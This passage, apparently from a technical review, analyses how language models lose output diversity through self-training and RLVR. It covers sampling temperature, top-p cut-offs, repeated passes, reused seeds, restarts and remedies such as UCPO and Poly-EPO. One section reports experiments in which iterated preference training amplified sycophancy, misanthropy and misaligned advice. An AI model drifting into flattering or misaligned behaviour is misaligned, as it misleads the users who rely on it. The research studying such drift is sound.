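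When each model trained only on its predecessor's output, the share of true expressions first fell by about 20%, then rose to 100% by the sixth generation. By the 39th, the model produced only one expression. Judged by correctness alone, the models would have appeared to improve. When the data accumulated and 10% of each addition was new real data, diversity still declined, but much more slowly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 favoured common outputs, so neutral drift was not the only cause of the lost diversity.

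Counting different outputs can also be a misleading way to measure diversity. Gilestro found that two small networks trained on sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. The networks lost diversity more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts, but some of the variety was spurious. An image autoencoder had the opposite bias. It started with 30 kinds of handwritten digit, classified by numeral and stroke thickness, and produced only one kind after fifteen rounds of training on its own output. When about 10% of the training images in each round were real, it kept all 30.

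## Which choices in sampling and training turn random drift into steady narrowing?

Random drift turns into steady narrowing when a model is no longer trained on fresh, exact samples from its own distribution. Developers often cause this unintentionally by sampling at a low temperature, cutting off unlikely tokens or training on the same answer twice. How far the narrowing goes also depends on whether each round of training continues from the last model or restarts from the original one.

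### Temperature as the strength of reinforcement

When the frequency-copying learner keeps all its past samples, sampling at temperature T makes it a reinforced process with W(k) = k^(1/T). The temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T, so the learner picks an answer it has k samples of with probability proportional to k^(1/T).

By the summability test, any sampling temperature T below 1 eventually traps this learner on one answer permanently. For example, T = 0.5 gives the urn with squared weights. T = 1 gives Pólya's urn, where the shares stay skewed, and at temperatures above 1 the shares even out.

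The next table shows a learner that starts with 60 real samples of answer A and 40 of answer B, then adds its own samples one at a time. The figures leave out sampling noise.

| Temperature | W(k) | A's share at 1,000 samples | At 10,000 | At 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | k² | 89% | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| 0.8 | k^1.25 | 67% | 77% | 96% |
| 1 | k | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | √k | 53% | 51% | 50.1% |

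At a temperature of 0.5, B gains only about 80 more samples, however long the process runs. At 0.8, permanent trapping is too slow to matter in practice, and B becomes rare long before it happens. The formula for attraction time implies that the chance of both answers still turning up only halves when the number of samples grows a millionfold.

A learner that discards its old data narrows much faster, because each round multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/T, where T is the temperature. If we again ignore noise, then at a temperature of 0.8 with 100 samples per round, A's share rises from 60% to 95% in nine rounds. If the learner keeps its old samples, A reaches only about 66% in the same time.

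The urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth covers all these cases. As Franchini explains, its "urn function" gives the probability that the next ball is black for each possible share of black balls. The share tends to rise where this probability is higher than the share and fall where the probability is lower, so it can settle only where the two are equal. At temperatures below 1, an even split between two answers is unstable because any lead tends to grow. Above 1, an even split is stable. At exactly 1, the probability always equals the share, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall.

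The same function gives the amount of outside data needed to offset a low temperature. Suppose a fraction λ of the new samples comes from a source in which A and B are equally common. The even split becomes stable once λ exceeds 1 − T. That requires more than 20% outside data at a temperature of 0.8, and more than 50% at 0.5. With only 10% outside data at a temperature of 0.8, the shares settle near 88% and 12%, so the learner stays strongly skewed but never loses the rarer answer.

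*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves related results for models with any finite number of outputs. The model starts from a fixed set of outside data, adds its own samples and retrains on everything. It can copy the data imperfectly, as long as its error stays below some bound.

With a temperature below 1, most outputs end up with a probability close to zero. As the copying error approaches zero, a single output gets nearly all the probability from almost any starting point. Above 1, some outputs may get stuck near zero while the rest become almost equally likely, which preserves some variety but can make a rare mistake as common as a good answer. In both cases the proportions in the original data disappear, however large that dataset was. At exactly 1, the model moves only a limited distance from its starting point if its copying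 errors average out to zero, and a larger initial dataset makes that distance smaller. The theorem does not establish this limit for errors that consistently point in one direction.

Marchi and colleagues do not use the theory of reinforced walks, so the link to the summability test is an inference from the shared formula. The urn theorem is stricter, since it shows that the losing answers stop appearing altogether, but the result for closed loops allows for a learner that makes errors.

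### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose p is 0.95 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The program drops the third and raises the others to 0.9375 and 0.0625. If the probabilities are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, it picks the first token every time.

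For a learner that copies frequencies, this cut-off is a trap in the strict sense. With two answers, the cut-off has no effect while each has a probability above 5%, but once one falls to 5%, the learner never samples it again. Random drift therefore only has to lower an answer's probability to 5%, not to zero, to eliminate it permanently.

When many answers are possible, top-p sampling narrows the distribution even without drift. If 1,000 continuations are about equally likely, sampling with p = 0.95 excludes about 50 of them. If a learner then copies the remaining 950 exactly, the next round of sampling removes another 5%, and about 600 are left after ten rounds.

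Sumit and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3-1.7B. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of the steps, so the sampler had no choice at those steps. After five rounds of training, that share had risen to 90%. The cut-off removed 19% of the model's entropy at the start and 36% at the end. Truncation therefore strengthens itself, because a more confident model leaves the sampler with fewer alternatives.

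### Training on the same answer twice

The zero-gradient argument applies to a model that trains once on an exact sample from its current distribution. That training step changes the distribution, so the sampled answer no longer comes from the current one. A second pass on the same answer pulls the model further towards what it happened to sample.

For example, suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and trains on one sampled answer with a step size of 1. If the sample is A, its probability rises to 0.86 after one pass and 0.89 after two. If the sample is B, its probability rises to 0.55 and then 0.75. The expected entropy falls from 0.72 bits to 0.67 after the first pass and 0.57 after the second. The second pass lowers entropy about twice as much as the first, although it adds no new information.

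In the standard version of Sumit and colleagues' loop, the model answered each trivia question once per round, sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, and then trained on every answer twice. Over four rounds, the average entropy of its answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token.

The researchers then changed the sampling and the number of passes separately.

| Sampling and training | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds | Runs |
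|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, two passes | 79.5% | 40% | 3 |
| Exact sampling, two passes | 85.6% | 54% | 1 |
| Top-p, two passes on half of the answers | 88.1% | 60% | 3 |
| Top-p, one pass | 94.4% | 79% | 3 |
| Exact sampling, one pass | 100.3% | 101% | 1 |

Repetition accounts for most of the narrowing, and truncation accounts for the rest. In the third row, the model trained for two passes on half of the answers, which takes as many steps as one pass on all of them. It still lost more entropy than it did with one pass on all of them, so the benefit of a single pass does not come only from training less. The last row, with neither repetition nor truncation, is the single run mentioned earlier in which entropy stayed flat.

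Other changes to the data moved entropy in the expected directions. Training on two different exact samples per question, again with two passes, kept 90% of the entropy per round. Training on only the half of the answers the model was most confident about kept 83%, compared with 88% for a random half, but the researchers tried this selection only once. Replacing half of the answers with correct ones from the dataset raised entropy by 31% per round.

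The narrowing hardly changed the model's accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, which went from 57.3% to 56.7% in the standard loop. But on the fifth of the questions where the model's confidence was highest, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%. The experiment covers one small model and answers of at most 32 tokens, so these effects could be much larger or smaller for long essays or chains of reasoning.

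### Reusing the same random numbers

Sampling can go wrong even when every token has the correct probability. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studies vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM chooses tokens by a race like Rubin's, in which each token's waiting time has a mean of 1 divided by its probability. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the random draws used to compute these times.

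If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same random draws at a given position in the text. A token favored by those draws is then sampled in many unrelated texts at once. If the next round uses the same seed, the draws favor that token again, after training has already made it more likely.

Liu and Han tested this with StableLM-2-1.6B. In each round, the model continued 4,200 prompts from Wikipedia, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The table shows the fraction of distinct four-word sequences in the texts before training and after three rounds.

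| Draws | Same seeds in every round | New seeds in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Separate for each prompt | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |

Diversity collapsed only when the prompts shared the same random draws and every round repeated them. One phrase eventually appeared in every text. Seven models from five families showed the same contrast. The fraction fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with shared, repeated draws but stayed at 0.98 or above with independent draws. At a temperature of 0.7, however, repeated draws caused no such loss in the two models tested.

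Their simplified mathematical model shows why reusing a draw matters. Let p be a token's probability and x its random draw, which averages 1. The token is chosen in a fraction e^(−x(1 − p)/p) of the texts. With p = 0.1 and a lucky draw of 0.05, this is 64%. If each round of training moves the token's probability halfway to its share of the texts, and the draw stays the same, the probability rises from 10% to 37%, then 64%, then 81%. With a new draw in each round, the gains and losses average to zero.

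Correcting the sampling afterwards only partly repairs the damage. When the model that had been trained on repeated draws generated text with separate seeds, the fraction of distinct sequences recovered to 0.82, but the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts.

This flaw may have affected earlier experiments on model collapse. Liu and Han found that a published study by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues had sent 64 identical prompts at a time with a single seed. In one round's data, three quarters of the texts occur 54 to 60 times each. It is unclear how much this influenced the study's results, and Liu and Han did not check other published experiments for repeated seeds. Even with independent seeds, three of the eight models they tested became incoherent within three rounds while their output still scored as highly diverse.

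### Starting again from the original model

If developers start each round of self-training from a fresh copy of the original model, only the generated data carry over from the previous round. If they continue training the latest model, its changed parameters carry over too.

Restarting from the original model each round can limit the narrowing. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 60%, the sampling temperature is 0.8, and each round of training moves the model halfway from its starting point to the distribution of the samples. A's probability settles at about 63% if every round starts from the original model, but reaches 78% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty if every round starts from the latest model. Restarting works like a steady supply of outside data, because the original model contributes half of the result each time. Its effect would be weaker if training reproduced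 the samples more closely.

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of loop over 50 rounds, starting from technical documentation. A separate, fixed program converted each of the model's responses into a list of 384 numbers, and the researchers measured how widely the responses spread across these 384 dimensions, on a logarithmic scale. The measure fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 when the parameters carried over. This means that, averaged over the dimensions, the squared spread fell by about a third with restarts and by 98% without them.

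The result differs on their other measure, which includes a worst-case allowance for responses outside the observed sample. That measure fell by 142 with restarts but by only 2 when the parameters carried over. Gu and colleagues argue that the allowance hides the early stages of collapse, but the tenfold difference still depends on which measure one trusts.

When Liu and Han used independent seeds with StableLM-2-1.6B, carrying the parameters forward gave about the same diversity and text quality after three rounds as restarting did, and both measures stayed level through the fifth. This result may be compatible with the longer experiment, where the steepest decline began only around round 20. Still, the five stable rounds show that carrying parameters forward doesn't always cause rapid narrowing.

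### When a trait grows stronger

A model could also drift towards an attitude or style without repeating sentences. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether self-training strengthens such tendencies (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026). They first trained models to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Each model then generated training data for the next. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

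When the models learned by imitating earlier outputs, traits usually persisted or faded. In one set of experiments, where the models generated free-form documents and each round restarted from the initial model, only 12 of 270 runs amplified any of the three traits tested. A 32-billion-parameter model amplified two of these traits with 30 documents per round, but neither with 50.

Amplification was also fragile in experiments with chat responses. The researchers reran settings that had produced it, using new random seeds. It recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the first-stage model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model as well. The amplified models often became incoherent, and one ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

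Preference training, by contrast, reliably strengthened traits when each round continued from the latest model. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They took the preferred response from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newer version. Optimism and bliss increased greatly, misanthropy moderately and misaligned advice only slightly.

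This amplification almost disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model. In the one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, the trait stopped growing after the second round. Restarting matters because it prevents increases from accumulating across rounds. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of responses and each round adds 0.5 to its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it appears). If the increases accumulate, the trait appears in 94% of responses after ten rounds. If every round starts again from 10%, it never exceeds about 15%.

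When the researchers trained a model continually on its own documents, without any preferences, the trait was not amplified, so carrying the parameters forward was not enough by itself. This fits the zero-gradient argument, since imitation alone supplies no consistent direction, whereas each preference pair pushes the model away from its original behaviour. The experiments were small, with at most about a thousand generated examples per round and 12 test questions per trait, so they don't show what happens in the much larger training runs of commercial models.

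Wording sometimes became more varied as the traits strengthened. Roe and colleagues measured the effective number of choices the model had for each next token. In the preference experiments on optimism, this number initially rose with the trait, and it fell sharply only in three runs where the text lost coherence. A model can therefore become more uniform in attitude while its words become harder to predict, and measuring token entropy would not detect the change.

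## What changes when only rewarded outputs are reinforced?

When training reinforces only correct answers, the most common correct answer tends to gain probability relative to other correct answers. Retraining on unselected outputs has no such tendency. The effect weakens as accuracy approaches 100%, and once every answer is correct, only sampling noise can shift probability between them.

### The expected step for two correct answers

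Suppose a model gives answer A to a problem 40% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. Both are correct and receive a reward of 1. The other 40% of its answers are wrong and receive a reward of 0, and we treat them as a single option. The average reward is therefore 0.6.

Assume that each option has its own logit. Raising one option's logit by a small amount d increases its probability p by p(1 − p)d, at the expense of the other options in proportion to their probabilities. The average reward then changes by d × p × (the option's reward − the average reward). A policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to this effect, so the expected step is

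change in logit = step size × p × (reward − average reward)

With a step size of 1, the example gives:

| Option | Probability before | Reward minus average | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | +0.4 | +0.16 | 0.469 |
| B | 0.200 | +0.4 | +0.08 | 0.217 |
| Wrong | 0.400 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.314 |

Both correct answers gain, but A gains more because the model samples it more often. It was twice as common as B and is now 2.17 times as common. The gap between their logits grows by

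step size × (probability of A − probability of B) × (1 − accuracy)

If every answer earned the same reward, the last factor would be zero, which is why unselected retraining has no expected pull.

The advantage compounds. With many small steps and no sampling noise, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Accuracy | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 69% | 21% |
| 99% | 88% | 11% |
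| 99.9% | 96% | 4% |

B's probability rises slightly at first, while the wrong answers lose probability, and then declines. The pull weakens as accuracy rises, but too slowly to stop B's probability from falling toward zero. After t steps of size 1, it is roughly 1/√t, or about 1% after 10,000 steps.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same proportionality for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of RLVR. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division strengthens the pull late in training. At 99% accuracy, it raises the factor of 1 − accuracy from 0.01 to about 0.10.

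### A reward that treats all correct answers alike

The reward does not require this narrowing. The usual RLVR objective is the total probability of correct answers, and Lochab and colleagues prove that any policy that gives only correct answers maximises it. If A and B are both correct, a model that always answers A therefore scores as well as one that splits its answers evenly between them.

The pull comes from how gradient steps act on logits. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal update, which raises expected reward as much as possible for a given penalty on changing the policy. This update multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. In the example, it would reach 90% accuracy with A at 60% and B at 30%, instead of 69% and 21%.

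Lochab and colleagues tested GRPO on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs. After 300 steps, the entropy among correct outputs had fallen from 87% of its maximum to about 16%. When all three started equally common, one still came to dominate in every run, but not always the same one, because sampling noise broke the tie and training amplified the lead.

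The process resembles steeper-than-linear reinforcement more than Pólya's urn, which they compare it to. Each color's expected share in the urn never changes, but A's lead over B grows on average while some answers are still wrong, so the comparison understates the pull toward A.

A fall in a model's overall entropy is weak evidence of this narrowing. Huang and colleagues split entropy into three parts: uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, variety among correct answers, and variety among wrong ones. Suppose the correct answers have an entropy of 1 bit and the wrong ones 5 bits. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, total entropy falls from 4 bits to about 1.9, even if the correct answers stay as varied as before. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

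### When a worse answer can win for ever

If rewards differ in size, training can also settle on an inferior answer. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, analyse this risk with a quantity they call the committal rate. It measures how quickly training would concentrate probability on one answer if the model happened to sample that answer at every step. If the combined probability of all other answers shrinks as 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

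They prove that a training rule can be certain to reach the best answer only if the committal rate of every worse answer is at most 1. The probability of sampling the same answer forever is the infinite product of that answer's probabilities at each step. This product is above zero exactly when the probabilities of sampling any other answer at each step have a finite sum.

The summability test for reinforced walks has the same basis. In an urn with W(k) = k^ρ, after k draws of one colour the probability of drawing another is roughly proportional to 1/k^ρ, so the committal rate is ρ. The limit of 1 therefore separates linear from strong reinforcement. Mei and colleagues do not mention reinforced walks, so this parallel is an inference from the formulas. The summability test is more precise at the boundary, because remaining probabilities of 1/t and 1/(t × (ln t)²) both have a committal rate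 of 1, but only the second has a finite sum and allows permanent trapping.

Mei and colleagues show that the ordinary policy gradient for a softmax, which has a committal rate of 1, cannot keep sampling a worse answer forever. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to speed up learning, has an infinite committal rate. When it uses samples, each update raises the sampled answer's logit by the step size times the reward, divided by the answer's probability.

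Suppose a worse answer earns 0.5 and a better one earns 1, both start at 50%, and the step size is 1. Under the natural gradient, if the learner's first three samples are all the worse answer, that answer's probability rises to 73%, 84% and then 91%. From the start, the learner has about a 24% chance of never sampling the better answer. Under the ordinary rule, the chance that the first 100 samples are all the worse answer is only about 0.6%, and the chance of an unbroken run approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

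With exact gradients, the natural rule looks better because it raises the logits of equally rewarded answers by the same amount, which preserves their proportions, and it approaches the best answer exponentially fast. When the rule learns from sampled answers, it may not preserve those proportions. If both answers in the example earned 1, each would have about a 41% chance of being the only one the natural rule ever sampled.

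Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If a rule commits to some worse answer at the same rate as to the best one, it can be certain to find the best answer only if it has no chance of converging faster than 1/t. They suggest running several independent copies of a fast rule and keeping the best result. If half of all runs fail, ten runs will all fail about 0.1% of the time.

These theorems assume that every answer earns a positive reward, so they don't apply directly to RLVR with rewards of 1 and 0. If training uses those rewards without subtracting an average, sampling a wrong answer doesn't change the model, so it can't start a self-reinforcing run. One correct answer can still be reinforced until it crowds out the others. If a worse answer earns partial credit, the learner could also get trapped on it.

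### Path-finding on a random graph

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the loss of correct alternatives in a task with an explicit graph. It treats planning as finding a path through a graph. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, each arrangement is a vertex and each legal move is an edge. The main experiments used a random directed graph with 100 vertices, in which each possible edge had a 15% chance of being included.

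They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to write out a path from a given start to a given goal. They first trained it to imitate ten random paths for each of about 20% of the start-goal pairs that a path could connect. They then used policy-gradient training on the same pairs, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Finally, they tested the model on pairs it had never seen.

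Policy-gradient training reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. To measure diversity, the researchers counted the distinct correct paths among 100 attempts at the same pair. This number fell throughout training, even after accuracy reached 100%, until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved at first but declined once diversity had run low. Further imitation of the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on unseen pairs, so reinforcement helped for a while. The researchers attribute this benefit to the model learning from new correct paths it found itself.

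Their diversity theorem covers the stage after accuracy reaches 100%. It assumes that the model's choice of next vertex depends only on the current vertex and the goal, and that invalid choices have zero probability. Under these conditions, the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's choices and an even spread over all valid next vertices never decreases. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ.

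Suppose a model gives two valid choices a probability of 50% each, then makes one update with a step size of 1. The first choice's probability rises to 73% if the model samples it and falls to 27% if the model samples the second. Its average probability is still 50%, but either way the split is now uneven and its entropy has dropped from 1 bit to 0.84. This is the same neutral drift as before, but only among correct answers. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result, under a technical condition on the entropy function, for a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples.

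The drift occurs only if training keeps reinforcing correct answers after all of them are correct, as it did in this study. In GRPO, a group of entirely correct answers produces no update, because each reward equals the group's average. The end state of one path per pair is best described as practical confinement. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a path with zero probability from a very rare one, and the committal rate of the ordinary policy gradient suggests that noise alone would not eliminate a path completely.

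A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving far from the base model, its version before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues prove that, at a stable point, the probability of each choice is either zero or its base-model probability multiplied by e^(v/λ) and rescaled, where v is the chance that the choice leads to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty.

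If A and B in the earlier example have v = 1 and the wrong option has v = 0, a penalty of λ = 1 gives an accuracy of about 80%, and λ = 0.2 gives about 99.6%. A remains twice as common as B in both cases. In the path-finding experiments, stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy and limited the possible improvement on unseen pairs. Because this penalty preserves the base model's weaknesses as well as its variety, it works best when that model is already good.

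Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains each logit to estimate the future reward of a choice instead of making successful choices ever more likely. They gave the model a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each move along a nonexistent edge. In theory, the logits of all valid choices then converge to 1, so none is favored. In the experiments, Q-learning preserved diversity, matched the policy gradient's training accuracy and did significantly better on unseen pairs.

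This alternative needs a way to check individual steps, because Q-learning's accuracy was close to zero when the only reward was for a valid complete path. Checking steps is easy on a known graph but much harder for an argument in ordinary language. Accurate sampling would also require a temperature below 1. The theory puts the logits of invalid choices at 0 or −1, so at a temperature of 1 a valid choice would be only 2.7 or 7.4 times as likely as an invalid one.

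### Training on problems already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most RLVR updates go to problems where further training can no longer expand what the model can solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%. At that rate, its pass@256 is within about one part in 10^15 of 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely improve pass@256.

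In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight attempts per problem. Problems the model solved in at least seven of the eight attempts took up 16% of training at the start and 64% at the end. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

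During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Pass@256 still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that the base model could solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on both harder benchmarks rose above the base model's level. This was possible because each failed attempt earned −1 and so became less likely, which left more probability for other approaches. With standard GRPO, the model would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed.

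A model can solve a problem once in eight attempts and still be unlikely to solve it in 256. With a true success rate of 0.1%, it will occasionally succeed within eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only about 23%. Chen and colleagues account for this by averaging over the success rates that could have produced the observed result. They find that the same increase in a problem's success rate raises pass@256 about 3% as much after one success as after none. The argument therefore holds for most problems but can misclassify the hardest ones.

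Overtraining on solved problems wastes updates, but that alone does not explain why those updates cause narrowing. The model should be pulled least towards common answers when nearly all its answers are correct, yet training only on problems with higher success rates tended to reduce pass@256 more. Noise is a plausible cause, since rewards of +1 and −1 keep reinforcing whatever the model samples even when all eight attempts are correct. Updates on solved problems can also change the model's answers to unsolved ones, because both depend on the same parameters.

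### What the remedies gain and cost

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, UCPO, gives more of the credit to correct answers to which the model assigns low probability. They compared it with GRPO and several alternatives on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the differences from GRPO in percentage points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with each range covering the three models.

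| Change to training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| More credit for unlikely correct answers (UCPO) | −2.0 to +0.2 | +3.5 to +4.8 |
| Bonus for overall entropy | −2.7 to +0.6 | +0.2 to +2.1 |
| Extra credit at uncertain tokens | −2.0 to −1.0 | +0.7 to +4.0 |
| Smaller updates on easy prompts | −2.7 to −0.7 | +1.5 to +3.2 |
| Rewarding pass@k directly | −6.7 to −4.7 | +0.2 to +3.1 |

UCPO has the best balance in this comparison, but its largest gain in pass@64, 13 points for one model on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts to only four more problems out of 30. The overall entropy bonus helps less because it also rewards variety among wrong answers. In the test with 20 outputs, increasing that bonus moved probability from correct outputs to wrong ones.

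In theory, UCPO's only optimum is an even spread over correct answers. In practice, it can redistribute credit only among the correct answers in the current group, so it can't recover a correct answer that the model no longer samples. It also scales the credit by GRPO's advantage, which is zero when the whole group is correct, so the correction stops then.

Chen and colleagues tested simpler changes based on their overtraining account. They started with a method that gives successes less weight than failures. Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, builds on it by concentrating training on problems with few or no successes. The table gives percentages on the two harder benchmarks.

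| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Less weight on successes, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Same, skipping problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

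Stopping early recovers much of the lost coverage and saves computation, but lowers pass@1 by two or three points. Gating recovers all of the lost coverage with a similar drop in pass@1, but on these benchmarks its pass@256 does not noticeably exceed the base model's. Chen and colleagues used a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the best stopping point could be quite different for other training data or model sizes.

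Another approach is to add a bonus for rare answers. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) tested one on Qwen3-4B-Base in *Poly-EPO*. A second language model grouped eight attempts at each problem by reasoning strategy. An attempt with a unique strategy received the full bonus, an attempt that shared its strategy with three others received 14% of it, and attempts that all shared one strategy received nothing. The number of distinct successful strategies stayed roughly level during training, whereas under plain GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. But the bonus did not preserve the base model's coverage, since the base model had a higher pass@k than both trained versions from about k = 32.

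Orney and colleagues point out that the reward for correctness can outweigh a bonus for new strategies. If the full bonus is worth half as much as a correct answer, a wrong attempt with a new strategy can't score above average once accuracy exceeds 50%. Their alternative, Poly-EPO, scores whole sets of attempts by multiplying average accuracy by the fraction of distinct strategies. A set of four attempts with two correct answers and three distinct strategies would score 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. An unusual but wrong attempt can then receive credit for adding variety to a set that includes correct answers.

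Poly-EPO increased the number of successful strategies during training and improved pass@k by up to 20% on mathematics benchmarks. Its majority-voting accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's as the number of samples grew. However, the method needs a second model to judge every group and depends on how well that model recognises strategies. The product is also zero when every attempt in a set is wrong, so the method provides no signal on the unsolved problems that Chen and colleagues consider most valuable.

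Huang and colleagues instead modify the KL penalty so that it applies only to the proportions among correct answers. If correct answers A and B rise from 40% and 20% to 60% and 30%, the modified penalty is zero, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would penalize the change. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the modified penalty allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary one that preserved similar variety among correct answers. Unlike UCPO, it is meant to keep the base model's proportions, so a correct answer that was rare before training would stay rare.

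## Can a language model's reasoning be treated as a walk on a fixed graph?

At any moment in training, a language model's reasoning can be treated as a walk on a graph, but that graph changes as training continues. Most theorems about reinforced walks assume that the vertices and edges stay fixed while the weights change.

The most developed account of reasoning as a walk on a graph is the Concept Network. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for training on a single problem. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extended it to many problems at once.

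### States defined by what comes next

Hu and colleagues put two texts, each including its prompt, in the same predictive state if the model gives nearly the same probabilities to everything that could follow. The next token then depends only on the current state, so reasoning becomes a walk from state to state. Training changes the transition probabilities. This gives a rule for deciding when two passages count as the same step, which any graph of ideas needs.

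They argue that a model must merge many texts into one state, because d parameters can encode at most about e^d distinguishable distributions. But this limit is far too high to force any merging. For 1.5 billion parameters it is about e^1,500,000,000, while a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows only about e^100,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, the maximum response length in their experiments. Whether texts share states therefore has to be measured.

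### Three systems with similar learning curves

Hu and colleagues trained three systems with GRPO, rewarding only right answers.

| System | What training changes | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bare Concept Network | The transition probabilities themselves, on 800 vertices with 40 outgoing edges each | 128 pairs of a question vertex and an answer vertex |
| Small Transformer | 14,000 parameters that choose moves in a sliding puzzle with 120 positions | 500 pairs of a starting and a target position |
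| Language model | 1.5 billion parameters | About 40,000 mathematics problems |

In all three, the average reward rose quickly and then slowly, while correct answers first became shorter and then longer. When the bare network and the language model were each trained on only one problem, accuracy rose in a single sharp step, and answers became shorter without lengthening again.

Hu and colleagues consider the later lengthening the most informative similarity, since many kinds of training slow down after a fast start. In their account, paths grow longer because new questions attach to existing routes. Another explanation could be that the learner starts solving harder problems, which have longer solutions, later in training. They reject this for the bare network because its problems never change, but the set of problems it can solve does change. This objection is weaker for the puzzle, where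 every problem in a run has the same shortest solution length.

### How competing paths freeze into a tree

If two problems pass through the same vertex and need the same next step, rewards from both strengthen that step, and their paths merge. If they need different next steps, the problems compete. Hu and colleagues call this competition "frustration", a term from physics, and argue that positive feedback leaves only one winner.

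A small calculation shows where the feedback comes from. Suppose two equally common problems share a vertex. The first needs edge A and then succeeds with probability a, while the second needs edge B and then succeeds with probability b. If the walker takes A with probability p and B otherwise, the ordinary policy gradient changes the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

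If a and b are equal, training creates no expected pull towards either edge, only noise. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, training favours A. The walker then gets more practice at the steps after A, which raises a further and strengthens the pull towards A.

This conflict is unavoidable in the bare network because the walker keeps no record of which question it started from. A language model still has the prompt in its context, so training can split the shared state in two and teach a different next step for each problem. Hu and colleagues found that the language model, like the bare network, learned some problems and later forgot them, but they could trace the forgetting to competition at particular vertices only in the bare network.

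They then drew the network using only edges with a probability above 0.95. At step 20, it consisted of many small, separate trees. By step 50, one had become dominant, and by step 800, a single tree remained, in which many routes merge on the way to the answers. They call this an inverse tree and compare its formation to freezing.

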